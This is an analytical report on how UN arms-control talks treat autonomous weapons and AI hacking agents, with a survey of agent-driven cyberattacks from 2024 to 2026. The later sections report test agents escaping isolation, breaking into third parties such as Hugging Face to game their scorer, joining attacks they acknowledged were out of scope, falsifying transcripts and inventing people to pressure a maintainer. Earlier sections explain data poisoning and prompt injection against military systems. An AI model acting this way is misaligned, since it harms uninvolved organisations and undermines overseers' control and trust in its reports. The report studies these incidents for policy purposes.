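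The same session settled how a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, will work. It will hold a plenary every year and a review conference every five years. Between plenaries, one thematic group will discuss specific challenges and another will discuss capacity building. Campaign groups with UN consultative status can attend the plenaries and review conferences, while other organisations can attend only if no state objects. The group on specific challenges is probably the easiest place for a government to raise autonomous cyber operations. The Mechanism is far more open than the expert groups that Vignard described, so outsiders who work on autonomous weapons have a better chance of being heard there.

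### What the weapons group agreed and lost

In Geneva, the weapons group had agreed on eleven guiding principles by 2019, but its progress then slowed. It met in 2020 and 2021 but could not agree on a report for the Sixth Review Conference, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. The 2023 session did produce a report, but Pakistan's delegate recalled the negotiations unfavorably. In a United Nations transcript (2026), he described delegates being asked at one or two in the morning, passage by passage, whether they could live with the text, and deleting almost everything.

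The mandate for 2024 to 2026 was more ambitious, giving the group three years to draft elements of an instrument. Support for moving on to negotiations grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025, and *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reported that the number had passed 70 by the end of the March 2026 session. At that session the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

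The group adopted its report in September 2026 after more cuts to the text. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. The report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The changes also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law (IHL).

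These cuts matter more for software than for most weapons. An agent that works through a network in seconds leaves little time for supervision, so people must exercise much of their control during design and testing. Investigators need a traceable record to find out why it entered a particular system. In peacetime, the limits on hacking come from other parts of international law, such as the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. A government that later wanted to extend the Geneva text to cyber operations would have to restore much of what the group took out.

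### The November 2026 mandate

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, had to decide what would follow. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported finishing within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the last two days. Løvold plainly sympathises with the majority, and some of his account rests on what delegates said in the corridors.

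| When | The task | The product |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", both unsettled | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
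| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even in the two o'clock version, which no longer promised a treaty. Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold thinks the result gave both Russia and the United States what they wanted, since either can veto a later move to binding rules.

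UN officials were more positive. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding instrument is still possible. The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Both descriptions are accurate, because the parties had never before agreed to produce an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they agreed to this one only after removing nearly everything that would have committed them to its content.

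The adopted phrase leaves open whether software is covered. In Løvold's account, the arguments of those last days were about whether the instrument would be binding and whether it would contain new rules. He mentions no dispute over which technologies it should cover.

### Whether any delegation asked for cyber

In the opening parts of three public transcripts, from 3 March 2025, 6 March 2026 and 31 August 2026, no delegation explicitly asked to include or exclude cyber operations. Nor does such a request appear in the chair's 2018 summary of the debates on characterization and human control, or in Varella's report on the March 2026 session. This search covered only a few days of twelve years of talks, so a request could easily exist in a working paper or an unpublished conversation. Governments also did much of their bargaining in private. Varella notes that civil society was not present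 at informal consultations on two evenings in March 2026, and delegates drafted the November mandate in a closed meeting.

Israel came close to asking for cyber to be excluded. In the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), the transcript from 3 March, Israel's delegate argued that dropping "lethal" would widen the debate to fields outside the CCW's "mandate and expertise". Israel also wanted the text to focus on weapon systems, without making technological components "a distinct subject". This reasoning would apply to most hacking software, but the example Israel gave was law enforcement.

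Sierra Leone made the most useful intervention for anyone who wants software included. On the same day as Israel, its delegate objected to the phrase "integrated combination" because it might exclude systems whose parts work together without a physical connection. An agent that runs across several servers has that structure. But Sierra Leone was talking about weapons with distributed components, and nothing in its statement suggests it had hacking in mind.

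### Four explanations for the gap

The word "conventional" in the treaty's title is at most a weak, inferred cause of cyber falling between the two processes. It gives delegates an easy argument that software does not belong, but there is little evidence that anyone relied on it. In UN usage the word mainly separates ordinary arms from nuclear, chemical and biological ones, so a destructive program would count as conventional if it is a weapon at all. The repeated reference to the convention's "objectives and purposes" could also have been used to rule cyber out, but Biontino listed cyber operations as a topic under one mandate containing that phrase, and the chair of the 2017 group asked about virtual machines under another. Vignard expected a different objection, that cyberattacks are not "lethal".

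Disagreement over IHL in cyberspace has much better documentary support, although it explains the silence of the cyber talks in New York better than that of the weapons group in Geneva. The weapons group accepted in 2017 that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, so delegates could then use it to argue for human control. The chair's 2018 summary records the argument that control is not itself an obligation under IHL, but that the need to comply with IHL can justify requiring it. The cyber talks had no comparable agreement to build on. In written comments in 2020, Russia called it dangerous to apply IHL automatically to information technology, which in its view did not then fit the definition of a weapon. The United States wanted the talks to concentrate on how existing law applies and considered a new treaty premature.

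The dispute was still going on in July 2025. The United States, Italy, Brazil and El Salvador wanted the final report to acknowledge that states already use cyber operations in conflict and must obey IHL when they do. Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia, Cuba and China wanted to keep a commitment to "exclusively" peaceful use, because they feared that weaker language would legitimise force in cyberspace. Delegates compromised by removing "exclusively" and adding a reference to international law.

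Pakistan's position shows why this made human control hard to raise. In Geneva it is among the states that want the strongest rules on control over weapons, while in New York it defended language under which states should not use these technologies as weapons at all. Both positions aim at restraint, but a rule on how a commander must supervise a hacking agent presupposes that commanders will use one. The dispute cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the expert groups of 2013 and 2015 agreed on reports about international law and norms, and Vignard found no discussion of human control in the cyber groups at all.

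Cyber powers may also want to keep their freedom of action. That would help explain why delegates in New York dropped proposals for oversight of commercial intrusion tools, and why Russia and the United States weakened the Geneva text. But neither government's conduct fits a simple policy of avoiding rules. Russia demanded language in favour of legally binding measures on cyber in 2025, then refused even the word "negotiate" for autonomous weapons in 2026. The United States tried to get the cyber report to mention malware that adversaries plant in critical infrastructure before a conflict, which a state wanting complete freedom would have little reason to bring up. No public document shows a government keeping cyber out of the weapons talks to protect its own operations. Governments rarely write such motives down, so this explanation is plausible but can be neither confirmed nor ruled out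 from the public record.

Of the four explanations, the wish to keep a slow negotiation narrow is the best supported. Israel told the group in March 2025 that weapon systems alone were complicated enough. According to a United Nations transcript, South Korea urged colleagues on 31 August 2026 to change the characterization as little as possible because they had fewer than 30 hours left. In New York, the European Union's warning about duplication similarly gave delegates a reason to leave AI to someone else. None of these statements was specifically about cyber operations. The only direct testimony that anyone left cyber out to save time concerns the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which is a national policy.

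The timing also fits. Cyber operations and virtual machines appeared on the Geneva agenda in 2016 and 2017, when the group was still collecting topics and could easily add another. During the drafting of 2024 to 2026, every extra subject could give a government another reason to block consensus. Even a proposal to exclude cyber expressly would have started an argument about what the term means, and Pytlak had already counted more than 15 definitions. Saying nothing was the easiest course for governments on either side, which would also explain why a clear request is so hard to find.

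## Hacked weapons, the form in which cyber did enter the talks

Cyber entered the Geneva talks mainly as the question of whether an enemy could hack an autonomous weapon. The 2016 review conference's phrase, "risks posed by cyber operations in relation to LAWS", could cover operations by an autonomous system, but it more naturally describes operations against one. In a paper for the 2017 session, the chair asked whether autonomous machines could be "foolproof against hacking". Vignard interpreted the industry experts' answer as a clear no.

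No weapon with a computer in it would meet that standard, so the chair's question could not help governments tell acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. A more useful question would have been how much harm a hacked weapon can do before someone stops it.

Under one of the eleven guiding principles of 2019, states that develop or acquire new weapons of this kind should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing (feeding a system false information). This principle dates from 2018, because according to Digital Watch the group affirmed its principles that year and added only one in 2019, on human-machine interaction. It is weak even as a defensive rule, because a government can consider safeguards without adopting any. The same sentence also mentions the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapon, which suggests the group saw hacking mainly as a way for the wrong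 people to gain control of a weapon.

### How an enemy can compromise an autonomous weapon

One way to hack a weapon is through its supplier. Armed forces buy much of their software and hardware from companies that designed it for civilian customers, and often add military-grade security only afterwards. Someone working for the supplier may deliberately leave a hidden entrance in the code, and a programming error can also create one. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, judges that military use would require far more resistance to interference than civilian systems generally have.

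A flaw in the code may exist in every weapon of the same class, autonomous or not. But Vignard expected such flaws to go unnoticed for longer in autonomous weapons, because operators are further away and have fewer chances to interact with the system. Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk that one flaw disables a whole fleet, but systems with different algorithms then have to work together, and testing those combinations is slow and expensive.

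An enemy can also attack the communications link, either by jamming it or by using it to reach the weapon's computer. A weapon that is out of contact cannot report that something is wrong, and its operators may be unable to repair the software or recall it. Long deployments increase the danger, because an attacker has far more time to hack an underwater vessel on patrol than a missile in flight. Vignard cites the Heartbleed bug, which went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years in many of the world's computers, and an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before anyone finds and fixes them.

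Some people argue that jamming is a reason to make weapons more autonomous, since a weapon that doesn't need a communications link can keep working when signals are jammed. But operators also use the link to stop the weapon, so removing it gives up a means of human control to protect against one kind of interference.

An attacker can also deceive the sensors without entering the computer. Small changes to a stop sign can make a neural network classify it as a different sign, even when a person would notice nothing odd. The same technique could make a weapon mistake a protected vehicle for a target. A human check helps only if the person looks at the original image and has time to question the software's label.

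Tampering with training data happens before the weapon is in service. An attacker who alters the examples from which a system learns may be able to plant an error that appears only in rare conditions, so ordinary tests could miss it. Such an error is hard to investigate in a neural network because engineers often cannot trace an output back to its cause. Systems that only advise people are vulnerable too, and Vignard gives the example of Project Maven, a US military programme that uses machine learning to pick out objects in images.

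Military systems that use language models can be hacked in a way that her 2017 paper did not cover. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. Someone who expects a military system to read a certain document or web page can hide instructions there. A person reading the model's summary might notice something wrong, but a language-model agent may act on the instructions before anyone reads anything. There appears to be no public case of this happening to a weapon. The technique would also work against the attacking agent in the air-defence example, because the defenders could leave misleading text in their own network for it to find.

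Even an operator who is watching may not recognise an attack. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human", but it was not a fault. Vignard worried that operators who get used to surprising behaviour lose one of the signs that someone has interfered with the system.

### What tests on weapons have found

The best public evidence comes from tests of conventional US weapons. After a review in 2014, Michael Gilmore, then head of the Pentagon's operational test office, concluded that nearly all the weapon systems tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. Testers were still finding new weaknesses. In his annual reports, he identified problems in both software and communication links.

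The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It examined Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017, in which testers routinely found weaknesses that could stop a weapon from carrying out its mission. In one case a two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another test report showed that a weapons programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment.

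These results are old, and testers did not choose the systems to study autonomy, so the results do not measure how much autonomy adds to the danger. They still make it hard to assume that autonomous weapons will be secure, since those weapons have the same kinds of components, plus others that an enemy can deceive. The slow repairs matter as much as the initial findings, because a known flaw is more dangerous in a weapon that nobody is supervising.

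A successful attack could also do military harm beyond the first strike. Vignard imagined an enemy turning an autonomous weapon against its owner's forces or allies. The owner might then ground every weapon of that class until investigators could tell whether the cause was a malfunction, a human mistake or an attack.

### What survived in the drafts

The GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025 contains several measures that were written for other purposes but would also limit the damage from a hacked weapon. The words "cyber", "hacking" and "spoofing" do not appear in the text.

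| Measure in the December 2025 draft | How it would work against a hacker |
|---|---|
| The system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | It restrains the weapon's own software. An intruder who rewrites the target list is a human intervening, so the wording does not clearly cover the case. |
| People can deactivate the system in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself | It helps if the intruder has not taken over the same controls. |
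| States limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | It reduces the harm if the intruder cannot lift the limits. |
| States test the system, including in realistic simulations | Testers could include hostile interference, but the text does not require it. |

Hacking was not prominent in debate over an earlier version either. Writing for Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, Minor and Moyes (2025) reviewed the November 2024 draft in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE ‘rolling text’ on autonomous weapons*. They listed the draft's core elements and two major ones it lacked, and neither list included security against hacking.

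UNODA lists a further rolling text of 5 June 2026 and draft reports of 7 July and 3 September, followed by the final report. The debate on testing and legal reviews suggests that delegates had not returned to the subject of hacking. In a United Nations transcript from 2 September, Mexico, Australia, Singapore, Ukraine, Peru, Mozambique and the United Kingdom commented one after another on the paragraphs about testing and legal reviews. None of them mentioned hacking or asked to restore or remove a safeguard against it. This is only indirect evidence about the final wording, and it does not identify anyone who opposed such a safeguard. It fits a lack of interest better than a dispute that one side lost.

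The same delegations did argue about provisions that could have partly filled the gap. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the text to require "realistic" simulations, and Ukraine said tests should reproduce the actual circumstances of use. In a war, those circumstances include an enemy trying to interfere. The United Kingdom suggested requiring simulations only "when necessary".

The British delegate also explained what engineers usually mean by "traceable", a term the group later cut. A system is traceable if its history can be reconstructed, including where its data came from and how it reached its outputs. An investigator who suspects tampering with the training data would need that history. The United Kingdom did not object to the idea but preferred to mention only explainability, which would help less in finding out who had altered the data.

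At least one of the December measures seems to have survived in some form. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated its understanding that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". According to the United Nations transcript, it also said that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Governments have good security reasons for keeping both secret, but other states would then have to trust a claim of adequate protection.

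### The attacker's software stays outside the rule

If states turned the 2019 principle into a strict duty to protect their weapons, the side that owns the command network in the air-defence example would have to secure any autonomous weapons connected to it. The side that sent the agent could still give it any degree of freedom to choose its route and targets without breaching the duty, which concerns only the security of a state's own weapons.

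US policy already treats hacking as a danger to autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), these weapons must be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". A weapon that cannot stay within the limits its commander intended must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. The Pentagon's 2012 directive listed enemy cyberattacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of failure. The 2023 version, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) published with comments, applies to "kinetic or non-kinetic" force. Yet both versions exempt autonomous cyber capabilities, so the directive does not cover the Pentagon's own autonomous hacking tools.

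Duties to secure weapons probably restrain simple attacks by leaving attackers fewer ways in, but Vignard expected better-protected weapons to encourage more sophisticated cyber operations, which would in turn encourage more protection. Defence can also require autonomous software. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, competing machines had to find and repair flaws in their own code within seconds while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' systems. The Pentagon later hired the team behind the winning machine, Mayhem, to look for flaws in military software. A duty to secure weapons would give governments another reason to build tools that find and repair flaws, and such tools can also help attackers.

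Weapon rules would still apply to an attacker whose agent takes over an armed drone and selects its targets. The rules would be hard to follow because the attacker has probably never tested the drone and may not know its limits. A commander who cannot predict what a captured weapon will do arguably should not let software choose its targets. But the rules would not apply in this way to an agent that only blinds the drone or wipes its software, because the attacker never uses the drone as a weapon.

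The UN cyber talks have at least considered AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems together. At one session, recorded in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*, South Africa said it could support a new norm to protect against both. Such a norm could put duties on the attacker as well as on the owner of the targeted system.

### When two systems react to each other

An autonomous weapon can also cause unintended harm without being hacked. Vignard warned of a "flash conflict", in which automated systems on opposing sides escalate before people can intervene. She based the idea on stock market "flash crashes", in which trading programs interact to cause a sudden fall in prices even though each program works correctly.

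Her simplest example involves two online booksellers whose pricing programs pushed a biology textbook that normally sold for less than $40 to more than $23 million. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed it, found that one program set its price at about 0.998 times its rival's and the other at about 1.27 times, so each full round of repricing multiplied the price by roughly 1.27. At that rate, a $40 price passes $23 million in fewer than 60 rounds.

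One of the sellers undercut the other every time, yet the price still soared. Similarly, a state can program its system to respond with slightly less force than it meets and still end up in an escalating exchange if the other side's system overreacts. A network defence that automatically strikes back at the source of an intrusion could start such an exchange, and so could an attacker who deliberately provokes it. The systems might even belong to the same armed force, if they came from different suppliers and nobody had tested them together.

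The evidence for this danger is mostly analogy to markets. Prices can rise without limit, while weapons run out of ammunition and military systems may wait for orders. But a stock exchange can suspend trading in a crash, and two enemies have no common authority that could do the same for them.

Safeguards against hacking would not prevent a flash conflict, because both systems may be working as designed. A limit on the number of engagements that a weapon may carry out alone, like the one in the December draft, could interrupt a flash conflict involving drones or missiles. No such limit would apply to two network defence programs striking back at each other unless states accepted that the programs were autonomous weapons or wrote a separate rule for them.

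## What hacking agents have done, 2024 to 2026

DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge used purpose-built machines. In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that agents built on GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, could exploit publicly known flaws in real software.

The evidence since then comes from tests on simulated networks and from real break-ins, several of which nobody ordered. Nearly all the agents involved chose their own steps, but fewer chose whom to attack, which is the choice that matters more under the September 2026 characterization.

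### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an exercise called "The Last Ones" that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, was the first to finish the exercise. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

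By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This exercise focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery, so it is a more direct test of whether an agent could cause physical damage. The April version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its skill with industrial equipment was barely tested.

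AISI's staff chose the network, told the model to attack it and gave it a way in, and the model carried out the rest of the attack itself. But the simulated networks have no active defenders, they lack security software that real networks often have, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. An enemy's air-defence network is presumably well defended, so these results don't establish that an agent could carry out the task in the air-defence example.

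AISI also estimates how fast models are improving, using shorter, self-contained tasks. It defines a task's length as the time an expert needs to complete it, then finds the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. That revision raises the growth over a year from a little under threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then above both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

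Leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so AISI can no longer measure where those models begin to fail. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which keeps the results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

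Developers restrict access to their strongest models, but this doesn't hold other users back for long. AISI found that one open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding tool, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers stole data, but Anthropic described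 no damage or disruption.

People chose the target organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to get further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that each campaign had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for people. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploitation. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes approving the data to be taken.

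These figures measure the operators' labour better than their control. Someone who makes only five decisions may still make all the important ones, provided they understand what they are approving. Ten minutes might be enough to judge one exploit against one known server, but it is probably too little to judge hours of exploration in a network the operator has never seen. The operators also depended on Claude's account of what it had found, and Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as credentials that did not work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and it is just as much an obstacle to informed approval by the operators.

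PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that outside specialists had doubts. Some asked why malicious hackers would get dramatically better results from AI than other users, according to Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Claims "90% Autonomous" AI Hacking Campaign*. This is a marketing company's blog post, so it is a weak source for what researchers thought.

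What Anthropic published gives firmer grounds for caution, though they cast more doubt on the figure of 80 to 90% of the work than on the campaign itself. The company sells the model. It inferred the division of labour from request volumes and patterns of activity, and never defined the unit of work behind the percentage. It named no victims and gave outsiders no technical traces to check. The day after publication, it corrected the attack's peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

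### Spies and criminals in 2026

Later cases make the general picture more credible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time it published technical indicators for several. Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, included some who worked the way GTG-1002 did. In most operations, agents carried out or directed the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

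A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters used agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The shared supplier in the air-defence example creates the same danger, since a single break-in can expose many customers. Other attackers in this group, who targeted an energy company, claimed they could remotely control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. That would be a physical effect, but no one else confirmed it.

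Attacks of this kind can be very cheap. Reuters reported on 19 October 2026 that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. HuffPost Greece relayed that the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who watched the campaign, estimated that it cost $5,000 in computing power. That is about $50 per successful break-in. Some intrusions were shallow. Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack affected only a secondary page of product instructions. In one case, though, agents that had failed against a large company's main application searched for connected systems without being told to, and found a way in there.

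In November Google's threat analysts described what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack and attributed it to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers' system, exploit_agent, could find a weakness, develop an attack and launch it without anyone's approval. Google found it on an exposed server and inferred from activity there that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites (Kumari, *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*). This is good evidence of the system's capabilities but weaker evidence of what it did to any particular target.

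Google's claim to have seen a first is compatible with Anthropic's similar claim from a year earlier. GTG-1002's operators approved the move to exploitation, while Google says that exploit_agent needed no approval for that step.

On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available agent framework. Criminals had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and other sectors, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. For now such tools are fast but leave traces that defenders can spot.

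Switzerland also confirmed its first five cyberattacks carried out with AI agents that month. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. A break-in at an infrastructure operator does not necessarily interrupt its service, and the Swiss totals do not show how much the agents decided for themselves.

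The broadest count comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. It classifies the AI as autonomous in 25 of them, semi-autonomous in 67, and assisting a person in the other 197. Autonomous and semi-autonomous cases together rose from none of 27 attacks in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026, though some of that rise may reflect greater interest in reporting them. Only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers, so the database often repeats a single company's judgement about how autonomous an attack was.

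### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents got around the controls OpenAI had set up to isolate them from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI called the actions unintended. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

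METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit flaws in test software, but some of the tasks were impossible. Many agents began looking for ways to trick the automated scorer instead. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not named Hugging Face as a target, but the agents inferred that it might hold material relevant to their tasks. They joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope.

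METR's counts are approximate. Its team spent six days at OpenAI's premises and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. This is worrying because the transcript is the obvious place to look when trying to establish afterwards who chose a target.

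The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that three Anthropic models had compromised the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April, so they had gone unnoticed for months. It later counted four incidents and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

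In the most serious of the first three incidents, testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 a fictional company to attack, and a real company happened to have the same name. The model found the real company's systems online and treated them as the target, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. The testers had also wrongly told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic acknowledged in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that basic techniques were enough to get in. Norway had worried in Geneva about weapons that identify their targets badly, and the incident is a software example.

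AISI had its own incident in the last week of July, during a cyber exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the models internet access, with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not independent, however, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

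In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI contributed to this behaviour by mistakenly implying in some instructions that the exercise had no legitimate solution, and by not telling the agents to leave real people alone. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI could not establish when an agent recognised that its actions were real, or how far it treated them as part of a fictional test.

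During an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent also got into the database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public records. HuffPost Greece called this the first known case of an AI hacking a government network.

In all these tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards and were told to hack something, which made misconduct more likely than in ordinary use. The results are a poor basis for estimating how often a commercial product would attack a third party. The test conditions are closer to those of a military hacking agent, whose operators would also remove the safeguards and give it a hard objective.

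### Who chose the target

When the September 2026 characterization is applied to a network, "target" can mean an organisation or one of its computers. In several of these cases, one party chose the organisation and another chose the computer.

| Case | Who chose the organisation or person | Who chose the systems to enter | Who began the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated networks | Testers | The agent | The agent, on the testers' instruction |
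| GTG-1002 | Human operators | Mostly the agent | The agent, after a human approved |
| The hacker in the Reuters report | Unclear. He gave instructions, and the agents searched for targets | The agents | The agents |
| Hugging Face | The agents | The agents | The agents |
| The company with the same name | Testers named a fictional company, and the agent matched it to a real one | The agent | The agent |
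| AISI's internet-connected runs | The agents | The agents | The agents, though a human blocked the most serious attempt |

If the organisation is the target, GTG-1002's operators specifically determined it, and sub-paragraph (a) would exclude a lethal system that worked the same way, even if software picked every machine. If each computer is a target, the software did most of the selecting. The second reading fits IHL better, because distinction requires a judgement about the particular object attacked, and a ministry's network may include a clinic's appointment system as well as a command server.

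The Hugging Face case is much easier, since the agents selected the target on either reading. Agents at OpenAI chose a third party because it seemed useful for the task, and hundreds of others followed. This is the closest real parallel to the agent in the air-defence example that attacks a supplier nobody had named.

The case of mistaken identity shows a weakness in the exclusion. The testers had named a specific company, which is the kind of human choice that counts toward exclusion under sub-paragraph (a). But the software still had to work out which systems on the internet belonged to that company, and it got this wrong. A missile given coordinates has much less room for this kind of mistake.

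The word "engage" fits none of these cases well, because in most of them the agents are only known to have entered networks and copied data. One exception occurred inside OpenAI on 4 July, before the Hugging Face break-in, when heavy agent activity made an internal service unavailable. No human or agent appears to have intended that disruption.

### War, deaths and military programmes

None of these cases is a confirmed use of a hacking agent to cause damage in an armed conflict. The closest case involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, whose methods and targets Anthropic found consistent with Russian state espionage. According to Anthropic's September 2026 account, the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and targeted military and diplomatic staff. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development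 software for a drone's vision system. Agents ran much of the operation, and the human operator stepped in mainly to refine their workflows.

The theft could help one side in a war, but under the German and Costa Rican positions it would not be an attack. Anthropic also did not establish that the group belonged to the Russian armed forces. The case shows how much of a wartime intrusion people can already leave to software, but not whether they would let it choose what to destroy.

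None of these incidents has led to a confirmed death either. That weakens the argument that hacking agents already meet the loss-of-life test in paragraph 25, though the test concerns capability and does not require an actual death. Cooling Tower and the Swiss break-ins are relevant because industrial controls and infrastructure are the most likely routes from code to physical harm. Still, a takeover in a simulation falls short of a death that anyone could attribute to an agent.

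Little is publicly known about military programmes. The Pentagon hired the Mayhem team for defensive work. Its exemption for autonomous cyber capabilities suggests that it wanted to be free to develop them, but is not evidence of what it has built or used.

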